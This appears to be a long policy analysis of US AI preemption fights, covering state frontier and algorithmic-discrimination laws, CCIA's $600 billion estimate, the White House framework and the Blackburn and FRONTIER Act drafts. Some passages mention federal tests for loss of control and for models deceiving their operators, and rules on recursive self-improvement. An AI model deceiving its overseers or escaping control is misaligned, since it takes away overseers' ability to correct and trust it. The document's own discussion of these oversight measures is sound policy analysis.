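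In their letter against New York's RAISE Act, CCIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked legislators to target specific misuses of AI rather than the underlying models. A rule on automated hiring does roughly that, yet CCIA and NetChoice opposed Connecticut's. These positions are consistent only if the two groups think existing laws are enough and states should pass almost no rules specific to AI. A federal deal that displaced only discrimination laws, or only frontier laws, would only partly satisfy them.

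The Consumer Technology Association (2026) asked the Connecticut House on April 29 to narrow the bill. On May 7, CCIA asked Governor Lamont to veto it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Lamont signed it anyway, and his office announced the signing on May 29 (Bloomberg Government, *Connecticut’s Lamont Signs AI Law With Employer Notice Mandate*, 2026).

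### Business lobbying against Colorado's act

Colorado's SB 24-205 applied to any business that used a high-risk system, so it drew opposition from businesses outside the technology industry as well as from technology companies. This fits the pattern in Connecticut.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members come from every industry, made the act its main example of the cost of state AI laws. Jordan Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber, repeated the figure of 40,000 lost jobs that Evans and Langworthy had sent to the Commerce Department. The figure came from the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank, which also projected a $7 billion loss in economic output. Crenshaw wrongly described the act as dealing with discrimination "against forms of political expression". It dealt with discrimination in decisions about people on grounds such as race, sex and disability.

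The Chamber also used Colorado to estimate the nationwide cost of comprehensive AI regulation, and presented the result as the cost of a state "patchwork." A patchwork is costly because the states' rules differ, but businesses would still have to pay for Colorado's assessments and notices if every state copied its act word for word or Congress enacted it. The estimate is therefore an argument against strict rules on automated decisions. It does not measure the benefit of having one set of rules, and it has no bearing on SB 53 or RAISE, which place no duties on ordinary employers.

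### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA has published the largest estimate in support of the argument against a patchwork of state laws. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), published on November 28, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. House leaders were then trying to add preemption to the defence bill, and S&P Global (2025) repeated the figure in its coverage of that effort a few days later.

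The smaller part of the total, $39 billion, comes from cheaper government contracts:

1. The government will spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services, such as consulting and accounting, over ten years.
2. Workers who use AI are 15 per cent more productive, according to CCIA's own research.
3. Preemption raises AI adoption at these firms by 20 per cent, so their productivity rises by 3 per cent (15 per cent of 20 per cent).
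4. Competition makes the firms pass on the whole gain, and 3 per cent of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

Wagener offers no evidence for the 20 per cent in the third step. The calculation also works only if he means 20 percentage points, so that 20 more workers in every 100 start to use AI. If instead 40 in 100 already use it and preemption raises that number by a fifth, to 48, productivity would rise by 1.2 per cent and the saving would be about $16 billion.

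The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts with a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise US output by 1.5 per cent by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. The government collects about 17.3 per cent of national output in taxes, so it would collect $114 billion more in 2035 and $561 billion more over the decade.

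The Penn Wharton forecast is about the effect of AI, not preemption. Wagener nevertheless labels the higher path "GDP with federal preemption" and compares it with a baseline in which the gain from AI is zero, which credits preemption with the whole gain. His text supports a weaker claim, that without preemption adoption would slow and most of the benefits would arrive after 2035. If preemption were responsible for a tenth of the gain, the extra revenue would be $56 billion.

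He calls the estimate conservative because he chose the lowest of four forecasts of AI's economic effect. That choice does not address the main problem, which is how much of the effect depends on state law. Broadband Breakfast also cautions that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions, not an independent estimate.

Six months earlier, during the debate over the moratorium, Wagener had reached less than half the total. The two versions compare as follows, with the first from CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025):

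| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Extra adoption from preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Saving on federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra national output | $120 billion every year | Rising to about $660 billion in 2035 |
| Extra tax revenue | Up to $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | Up to $269 billion | $600 billion |

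The increase came from a different growth forecast and a different way of adding it up, not from new evidence about what state laws cost. CCIA used a similar method to claim that state AI rules could waste more than $2 billion of federal broadband money. It got that figure by assuming that the rules would make the $42.5 billion programme 5 per cent less efficient.

Neither version of the main estimate separates frontier safety laws from algorithmic discrimination laws. CCIA uses "discriminatory" to describe state rules that single out AI from other technologies. It counts 131 AI laws enacted in 2025 and expects each state to add two or three a year, each in conflict with another state's. MultiState found that about four in five new laws that year put no mandate on private developers or deployers. A law on how a state agency uses AI does not conflict with another state's deepfake law, and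 neither makes a consulting firm change its software.

The examples in the estimate fit discrimination laws better than frontier laws. Wagener imagines a contractor that has to certify one model for California and another for New York, or keep its offices in two states from working together. SB 53 and RAISE require nothing of a company that only uses a model, and they don't require a different version of a model for each state. Rules on automated decisions can come closer to Wagener's examples, because they apply to the company that uses the tool and vary more between states. Colorado and Connecticut now rely on notices, while New York City requires employers to assess hiring tools for bias.

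NetChoice had the same difficulty in its letter to Lamont. It listed Connecticut's frontier threshold alongside Colorado's discrimination rules and California's watermarking law, and claimed that many such obligations "directly conflict". These laws cover different subjects, so a company can obey all of them. Complying with several rules costs money, but a federal statute on the same subjects would impose that cost too.

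The argument that preemption is needed to avoid a patchwork of state laws is weakest for the frontier laws, because New York rewrote RAISE to resemble California's SB 53. A single federal rule would spare developers some duplicate work, but the savings would go to a few companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and government spending on accountants would barely change.

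## The March 2026 White House framework and the Senate drafts

On March 20, 2026, the White House told Congress which kinds of state AI laws it wanted federal law to override. The December 2025 executive order had asked the president's advisers for these recommendations. The White House published them in the four-page *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has no legal force. Its preemption terms separate rules on developing AI from rules on using it, and are stricter for rules on development. The framework names no state law and does not repeat the order's complaint that Colorado was making AI models give false answers.

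### What the White House asked Congress to preempt

The White House asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens" and to set one "minimally burdensome national standard". It then proposed three specific limits:

- States "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications".
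- States "should not unduly burden Americans' use of AI" when the same activity "would be lawful if performed without AI".
- States should not "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

States would keep three powers, which Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as "limited carve-outs". They could enforce laws of general applicability against AI companies and users, "including particular laws to protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers". They could use zoning law to decide where data centres go. They could also set rules for their own use of AI, for example in policing, schools and procurement.

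The protection for child safety laws is narrower than the exemption in the December order because it covers only "generally applicable" laws, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. A state law written specifically for AI chatbots might not qualify.

The White House's one recommendation about frontier models was that national security agencies should have enough technical capacity to understand them and should plan for any security concerns in consultation with developers. It did not propose that developers publish risk plans, report incidents or undergo audits, and it asked Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. If Congress followed this advice exactly, most of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would lapse with no federal rule to replace them. The failed moratorium would have had a similar effect, but only for ten years.

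### The line between development and use

A developer chooses the training data, trains and tests the model, and decides which safeguards to build in. A user applies the finished model to a task, such as screening job applicants. The White House did not define either term or specify whether releasing a model counts as development.

Frontier safety laws mostly regulate AI development. They apply to companies that train very large models and require those companies to describe how they test and secure the models. The White House's limit on development laws applies regardless of how burdensome a law is, so even a light reporting duty would be at risk.

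California could reply that SB 53 regulates disclosure, not development. This argument is weak, because a state that makes a developer write, publish and follow a safety plan is regulating development in the ordinary sense. The argument works better for incidents involving models the public already uses. Whistleblower protections are again a harder case, because they deal with employment.

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, imposed duties on both developers and users. In the earlier example of the Denver employer's résumé screen, the software company had to provide documentation as a developer, while the employer, as a user, had to carry out assessments, give notices and offer appeals.

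The employer's duties would depend on what Congress or a court considers an undue burden. Colorado's impact assessment was an extra burden on a lawful activity, because an employer that reads résumés by hand does not have to assess the impact of its method. But rejecting women for a reason unrelated to the job can violate discrimination law with or without AI, so a state could still ban that result under the White House's wording.

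The limit on liability could also protect the software's developer. If the employer discriminated unlawfully, Colorado's attorney general might have fined the developer for failing to take reasonable care. The developer would argue that the fine punished it for a customer's conduct, and Colorado would answer that the fine was for the developer's own carelessness. The frontier laws raise this dispute much less often, because their main penalties are for a developer's own failures.

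Cooley's *White House Releases AI Regulatory Blueprint* (2026) points out that the White House wanted to preserve consumer protection laws that may apply to AI. That would protect a state's ordinary consumer and civil rights statutes, but probably would not have protected SB 24-205, whose duties applied only to AI.

| State rule | Side of the line | Likely result if Congress adopted the framework |
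|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety plans and transparency reports | Development | Displaced |
| Frontier incident reports | Mostly development | Probably displaced |
| Whistleblower protection at frontier developers | Employment by a developer | Unclear |
| Colorado's 2024 duties on developers | Development | Displaced |
| Colorado's 2024 duties on deployers | Use | Displaced if the burden is "undue" |
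| Notices to consumers under Colorado's 2026 replacement act | Use | More likely to survive, because they are lighter |
| Technical documents for customers under the 2026 act | Development | Probably displaced |
| Ordinary civil rights law | Both | Preserved |

The same distinction between developing and using AI would divide a Texas law that took effect in 2026. According to WTOP News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, the law bans the development of AI that encourages suicide or crime and requires health care providers to disclose when they use AI to interact with consumers. Government agencies have a similar disclosure duty, which would fall under the exemption for a state's own AI. Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor at Yeshiva University, told the Associated Press that a federal law based on the framework could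 remove parts of the Texas law and leave others.

The White House's amendment to Tennessee's frontier bill, 18 days after the framework came out, is some evidence of how the administration applied the line in practice. The amendment left in chatbot rules that applied only to AI, so officials may have been more willing to accept AI-specific child safety laws than their written recommendations suggested.

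### Senator Blackburn's December proposal

Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, released a 291-page discussion draft two days before the White House published its framework. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) reports that she had criticised suggestions by Senator Ted Cruz and others to limit state AI rules without first passing a federal law. In her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she called her bill the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act and promised "one federal rulebook". A source told Axios that she had worked on the draft with the White House (*Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda*, 2026).

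The draft differed sharply from the plan Senator Marsha Blackburn had outlined in December 2025. That plan, summarised in her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, included a federal frontier law much like SB 53. Large frontier developers would have had to carry out protocols for managing catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. In return, the bill would have preempted state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

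Blackburn's December plan also required audits of high-risk AI systems, including those that employers and schools use, for discrimination based on "protected characteristics, including political affiliation". The summary lists no provision that would have preempted state laws on algorithmic discrimination. This first plan would therefore have replaced the frontier laws but probably left most of Colorado's act in force, although the executive order signed that month had singled out Colorado.

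### What the March draft required

By March, Blackburn had dropped the frontier section and its preemption clause but kept a separate programme under which the Energy Department would test advanced models. The bill, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, applies the programme to systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in the state laws. But the bill has no revenue test, so a small company that trained such a model would have the same duties as a large one.

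The programme would work as follows:

1. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Energy Department sets up classified tests for loss of control, deception of a model's operators, weaponisation by foreign adversaries, and threats to critical infrastructure.
2. Developers must take part and, on request, hand over materials that can include code, training data and model weights.
3. A developer that does not comply may not release its model, and faces a fine of at least $1 million a day.
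4. The department gives each participant a report on the risks it found, and recommends ways to contain them.
5. Within 360 days, the department sends Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which has to cover licensing and certification.

The bill would block a model's release only if the developer had not joined the programme or had not supplied what the department requested, so a company that did both could release a model that performed badly in the tests. The public would also learn less from the tests than it does under SB 53, because the tests are classified and the bill's testing title does not require developers to publish safety plans. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

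The March draft's bias provisions are narrower than the December plan's. The draft would require yearly independent audits of high-risk systems, but only for "viewpoint discrimination or discrimination based on political affiliation". Auditors would not have to check whether a hiring tool disadvantages women or Black applicants. Companies would send the results to the Federal Trade Commission, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

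The draft would also let individuals and state attorneys general sue developers in federal court over AI products that cause harm, including financial injury. A developer could be liable for a dangerous defect even when someone misused the product, if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. The White House, by contrast, wanted to stop states from penalising developers for what third parties do, but did not address whether Congress could penalise them.

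### Which state laws Blackburn's draft would displace

Blackburn's draft would displace few state frontier safety or algorithmic discrimination laws. The title on testing frontier models has no preemption clause, and a developer could take part in the federal tests and still comply with SB 53, so the state frontier laws would probably survive. The title on product liability overrides state law only where the two conflict. The March edition of the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* lists a general clause preserving "generally applicable" laws, but no general clause overriding AI-specific ones.

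Barnes & Thornburg concluded that many state laws on bias audits, transparency and algorithmic accountability might survive because of that savings clause. The stronger reason to expect this is that the bill had no provision aimed at such laws. An AI-specific act like SB 24-205 would not obviously qualify under the clause. Latham & Watkins, in *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), also judged the bill's approach to preemption more limited than the White House's.

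At least one supporter described the bill differently. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, quotes Mike Davis of the conservative legal group Article III Project. Davis credited Trump's order with a policy of stopping "algorithmic discrimination" mandates that "force false outputs" and said the bill put that policy into action. The draft's political audits reflect some of the same concerns, but they would not have stopped Colorado from enforcing its act.

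| | Blackburn's plan, December 2025 | Blackburn's draft, March 18 | White House framework, March 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal duties on frontier developers | Risk protocols, transparency reports and federal tests | Federal tests | None |
| Federal duties on bias | Audits covering protected characteristics and political affiliation | Audits covering viewpoint and political affiliation | None |
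| State frontier laws | Displaced | Probably survive | Mostly displaced |
| State algorithmic discrimination laws | Probably survive | Probably survive | Duties on developers displaced; duties on deployers depend on the burden |

### Other Senate proposals and a possible trade

Cruz had proposed much broader deregulation. Lawfare reports that his AI policy framework would cut state laws, federal rules and environmental permits. But his 2025 SANDBOX Act did not preempt state AI laws, according to CHRO Association's *SANDBOX Act proposed to advance AI innovation*. Cruz does not appear to have introduced a later bill that treats frontier and discrimination laws differently.

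The testing programme in Blackburn's draft closely follows the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. That bill deals with advanced models, not biased decisions. *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), a Fortune article by an advocate for AI safety legislation, still counted it among the main proposals before Congress in August 2026.

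Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reported that by June 2026 the White House was offering to accept the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital copies of people's voices and faces, and federal age verification in exchange for blocking state AI laws. Blackburn's draft already contained the first two. A deal on these terms could win over Blackburn, who had helped stop the moratorium, without adding any federal rule on catastrophic risk or algorithmic discrimination. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies had already told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that House leaders would probably try to exchange minimal child safety standards for broad preemption.

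### Reactions to the framework

House Republican leaders endorsed the framework the day the White House published it. Neil Chilson, a former Federal Trade Commission chief technologist now at the Abundance Institute, told the Associated Press that the framework looked like an attempt to "build a larger tent". Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objected that it lacked "strong accountability for AI companies".

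Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that some critics singled out the recommendation to bar states from regulating AI development. Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, called the proposal "Written by Big Tech, for Big Tech". Clarke's and Gottheimer's complaints would apply to the loss of either frontier safety laws or algorithmic discrimination laws. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* described the preemption terms neutrally. The association's members had disagreed about preemption since the moratorium.

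### The June order and the September accord

The administration paid more attention to frontier models over the summer. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on June 4 that Trump had just signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The order asked some companies to give the government 30 days to review a model before release, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The House bill that both articles covered made its own distinction between development and deployment.

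On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits each company to four measures:

- controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
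- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees both.

The external check resembles the yearly audit in Illinois's SB 315 and goes further than SB 53. But the accord is voluntary, and a company that broke its promise would face no fine. The quoted commitments do not include publishing a safety plan or reporting incidents to the government. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as self-policing. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

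Neither step appears to have changed the administration's position on state frontier laws. The published commitments do not mention the states, and the White House has not withdrawn its recommendation that Congress stop them from regulating AI development. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but does not specify whether Congress or the states should do so.

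The summer's actions weakened the argument that the risks behind the frontier laws are speculative. The leaked draft order had made that argument about SB 53, but less than a year later, in a document he signed, the president asked companies to guard against several of the same dangers. The March framework relied on a different argument, that AI development is a national security matter for the federal government, and a federal review programme fits that argument well. The administration could therefore take catastrophic risk more seriously and still want to preempt SB 53.

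## The House frontier bill and what a narrower deal would displace

In December 2025, Senator Blackburn outlined a trade in which federal rules on catastrophic risk would replace the states' frontier safety laws. She dropped it by March 2026, but two House members later took up much the same idea. On June 4, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a narrower bill based on the draft's frontier provisions. Trahan published a summary of a third version on November 19, after Democrats had won control of the next Congress.

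*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that she was persuaded by the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

### The June draft

The draft copied some of its transparency rules almost word for word from California's SB 53. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office. Reports would have been due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. Violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

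The draft's audit requirements were stricter than those in the state laws. A licensed "independent verification organization" would have checked every six months whether a large developer was following the rules and whether its safeguards were adequate, whereas Illinois's auditors will check only compliance.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists smaller differences. The draft counted a theft of model weights as an incident even if nobody was hurt, but did not count a model deceiving its developer. It had no equivalent of the disclosure statements that New York and Illinois require. Its whistleblower section protected only employees who reported violations of federal law. Bullock thought this was a serious defect, because a company could create a grave danger without breaking any law.

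In return, for three years, no state could have kept or enforced a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, such as setting training goals, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Three kinds of state rule were exempt:

- laws of general applicability;
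- powers that the draft itself gave to states, such as the power of attorneys general to help enforce the federal rules;
- laws on "post-deployment activities", such as distributing, offering or using an AI system.

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the federal transparency and audit requirements would have expired after three years, along with the freeze on state laws, unless Congress renewed them.

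Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" and used "preempted" only for other statutes. Roll Call pointed out that the draft made no such distinction. Under the draft, California could no longer have fined a developer for breaking SB 53's framework rules, though its attorney general could have enforced similar federal rules.

### Whether the June draft reached Colorado's law

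Colorado had replaced its 2024 act with SB 26-189 three weeks before the draft came out, and published accounts differed on whether the draft would preempt the new law. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt two California laws besides the frontier statutes: AB 2013, on training data, and part of SB 942, on marking AI-generated content. Roll Call's report of that list includes no Colorado law and notes that the draft exempted laws on use and deployment. Some commentators thought the clause would preempt only the three frontier laws, but Bullock concluded that it would "almost certainly" preempt Colorado's replacement.

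Considering the law's duties separately resolves most of the disagreement. The exemption for post-deployment activities would have protected the notices to consumers, because they are a rule on use. But developers must also give their business customers technical documents that cover training data. If the draft preempted AB 2013, as Trahan's office believed, it would probably also have preempted this Colorado requirement, which calls for much the same information.

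Bullock was therefore probably right about the duties on developers, but the notices to consumers would probably have survived. When federal law preempts part of a statute, courts generally leave the rest in force where they can.

The draft would have preempted more of the 2024 act, had that act still been law. The act's developer duties concerned how a company designed, tested and documented a system, which the draft largely treated as development. The act's rules for employers and lenders would mostly have survived.

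The draft's reach beyond these laws was uncertain because no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". Bullock expected judges to look at what a state law does in practice, not just at its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that California could not get around a federal ban on extra slaughterhouse rules by prohibiting the sale of the meat instead. By the same reasoning, a state law regulating companies that operate chatbots could be preempted if they could comply only by retraining the model. Bullock thought child safety laws such as Idaho's might be at risk for this reason.

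He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it preempted so much. He would have accepted what he called "one-to-one" preemption, in which federal rules on transparency, incident reports and audits replaced only state rules on those subjects. The July bill came much closer to this.

### The July bill

H.R. 9925 dropped the June draft's education, workforce and research sections and divided developers into three tiers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), each higher tier also has the duties of the tiers below it:

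- Every developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model and report critical safety incidents.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo an independent audit every year.
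- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period must also hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessments.

The top tier's assessments go beyond the state laws, which set no maximum level of risk. The verification organisation must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it finds that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary may then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days, or for renewable 90-day periods after making a formal finding.

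The bill makes this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Six weeks before the bill was introduced, the administration had used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock notes that in practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

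The preemption clause is in Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It bars states and local governments from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three subject areas, all tied to catastrophic risk:

- disclosures about how a developer manages risk, tests its models or describes their dangerous capabilities;
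- outside audits and other independent checks;
- reports of safety incidents to a government.

States keep their generally applicable laws and their rules for government use of AI. They may regulate companies that use or deploy AI, without imposing obligations on developers for building, testing or releasing models. They may also protect minors from harms arising from the use of AI systems, including through age verification and parental controls. Section 9 has no expiry date, and the sponsors' summary mentions none for the bill's other provisions.

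The sponsors limited the clause to catastrophic risk, so it does not cover Colorado's law. The exemption for deployers would not protect the technical documents that Colorado requires from developers, but the ban would not apply to those documents anyway if they concern ordinary business uses, because it covers only the three subject areas. AB 2013 would also remain in force for most purposes, because it requires training data summaries whether or not the data relates to catastrophic risk.

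### What "new" obligations are

Whether the existing frontier laws survive depends on the meaning of "new", which the bill doesn't define. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, SB 53 would already be in force, but the main duties of Illinois's SB 315 would not yet have taken effect.

If "new" refers to time, the bill would freeze state law. California could keep enforcing SB 53 but could not add an audit requirement. Illinois would argue that its audit requirement is not new because legislators enacted it in July 2026. A developer would reply that it does not take effect until 2028.

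If "new" means additional to the federal rules, California could keep duties that match the federal ones but not duties that go beyond them. The 72-hour reporting deadlines in New York and Illinois would be invalid if the federal deadline were longer.

The sponsors seem to have wanted to displace the state rules entirely. Trahan's summary describes the clause as "aimed at" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan promised companies a "single, clear national standard", which they would not have if three state laws stayed in force alongside the federal one. But a court would hesitate to treat the word "new" as meaningless, so a company that relied on the sponsors' intention could lose.

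If the ban is read to displace existing laws, it also reaches more companies than the federal duties do, because it applies to anyone who builds or owns an AI model, not only to frontier developers. For example, SB 53 requires a frontier developer that earned $600 million last year and spent $800 million on AI over the past three years to publish a safety framework. The federal bill would not require one, because the company's AI spending is below $1 billion, but it would stop California from requiring one. The Commerce Department could widen this gap, because the bill lets it raise the federal thresholds but not lower them.

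Conversely, a laboratory with $100 million in annual revenue and $3 billion in AI spending would need a framework under the federal bill but not under SB 53.

### The three versions applied

The November column assumes that Trahan keeps the July bill's subject areas.

| State law | June draft | H.R. 9925, July | Trahan's November summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework and testing rules displaced for three years; incident and whistleblower rules less certain | Framework, transparency and incident rules displaced or frozen; whistleblower protections survive | Stricter provisions survive |
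| New York RAISE Act | Framework and testing rules displaced for three years; incident rules and disclosure statement less certain | Framework, transparency and incident rules displaced or frozen; disclosure statement uncertain | Stricter provisions survive, probably including the 72-hour deadline if the federal one is longer |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, with audits also displaced | As in New York, with audits also displaced or frozen; whistleblower protections survive | Audits survive if they count as more protective |
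| Colorado's 2024 act, if still in force | Duties on developers mostly displaced; duties on deployers survive | Survives | Survives |
| Colorado's 2026 replacement | Technical documents probably displaced; notices survive | Survives | Survives |

The July bill would leave whistleblower protections in place because they regulate how a company treats its employees, which is not among the three subject areas. It is less clear whether the bill would preempt the disclosure statement requirements. The statements mostly identify a developer's owners and contacts, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. But the bill also bars states from requiring certain registrations as a condition of releasing a model, and New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate without a current statement.

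The signed December 2025 executive order named only Colorado's act, but the House bill focuses on frontier laws. The June draft would have displaced frontier rules and left most rules on the use of AI in place. The July bill would override or freeze the frontier laws without affecting either version of Colorado's act.

The House sponsors still agree with the White House on some points. The White House's March framework also asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, and White House officials had opposed a frontier bill in Utah. H.R. 9925 would have barred most of that bill's frontier rules but allowed its protections for children using chatbots. The main difference is that the House sponsors would replace the state duties with federal ones.

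### From a ceiling to a floor

Trahan's November summary replaces the July clause with floor preemption, Broadband Breakfast reports. This would let a state require tougher audits than the federal ones, whereas under the July bill it would have had to persuade Congress to require them.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the rewrite also expands federal incident reporting and requires disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 have no separate rules on recursive self-improvement. Trahan had not released the full text by November 29, so it is unclear which savings clauses she kept or whether the law would expire.

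### How to decide whether Illinois's audits are "more protective"

Unlike minimum wages, audit laws differ in too many ways to compare by a single number. The federal columns below describe the July bill because the November text is not public.

| | Illinois SB 315 | H.R. 9925, large developers | H.R. 9925, very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for coverage | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
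| Frequency | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly, starting within a year of enactment | Continuing assessment, besides the yearly audit |
| What the auditor judges | Compliance with the law's transparency section and with the company's own framework | Compliance with the company's own framework | Whether the safeguards reduce risk to an acceptable level |
| Licensing of auditors | None | None for the yearly audit | By the Commerce Department |

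For a very large developer, the federal requirements look more protective than Illinois's, because the federal assessor judges whether the company's promises were good enough as well as whether it kept them. Illinois's audit covers only whether it kept them. A company could therefore argue that the federal requirements should preempt Illinois's audit.

But for the developer with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in AI spending, Illinois would require an audit and the federal bill would not, so Illinois's law protects the public more. The same Illinois provision could therefore be preempted for one company and enforceable against another.

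The outcome is hardest to predict for developers in the middle tier. Both the federal bill and the Illinois law require a yearly audit and forbid financial ties between the company and the auditor. Illinois's audit covers slightly more, because it also checks compliance with the statute's transparency section, but the federal bill's fines can reach $1 million a day. A judge might keep Illinois's audit if the comparison were limited to the audits, but might not if it covered both measures as a whole.

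Bullock thinks the Illinois audit provisions are well designed but that the state lacks the expertise and rulemaking power to make them work. Companies choose and pay their auditors, so auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient. The Commerce Department could counter this by setting standards and revoking licences, but the July bill, like the Illinois law, has no licensing system for its ordinary yearly audits. If "more protective" refers to results rather than the text, a court would need evidence about how well each kind of audit worked, and none will exist for several years.

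Incident reporting raises the same problem. Suppose the final bill keeps the June draft's 15-day deadline and the July bill's list of incidents. Developers would then have to report every theft of model weights to the federal government within 15 days. Illinois gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, but it counts a theft of model weights only if someone is hurt. A court could keep both rules if it compared the laws provision by provision, while comparing them as a whole could leave only one in force.

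Who would decide which state laws the bill displaces is an open question, according to Broadband Breakfast. If the bill doesn't assign that decision to anyone, judges will make it when a company sues or contests a fine, and courts in different states may reach different answers. Congress has sometimes given an agency a role. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, state consumer finance laws that give consumers more protection than the Act does remain in force, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau may determine whether a law meets that test.

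For a frontier law, the obvious agency would be the Commerce Department, which the December order told to list "onerous" state AI laws. The department would then be judging some laws it had been instructed to oppose. Congress could reduce this problem by writing the comparisons into the statute, for example by treating any shorter reporting deadline as more protective.

Illinois might settle part of the question itself, because its act already allows a federal regime as a substitute if it includes comparable independent audits. If Illinois officials accepted the federal audits, developers could follow one set of rules without a court having to decide that the state law was weaker.

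### Whether Congress should trade away the frontier laws

Trahan, Obernolte and their co-sponsors argue that catastrophic risk is a national matter. In a June document, Trahan's office said transparency and audit standards would "belong" at the federal level. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's frontier bill, partly agrees. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he told a Washington conference on December 1 that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. He still plans to reintroduce his own bill, possibly as a stopgap until Congress acts.

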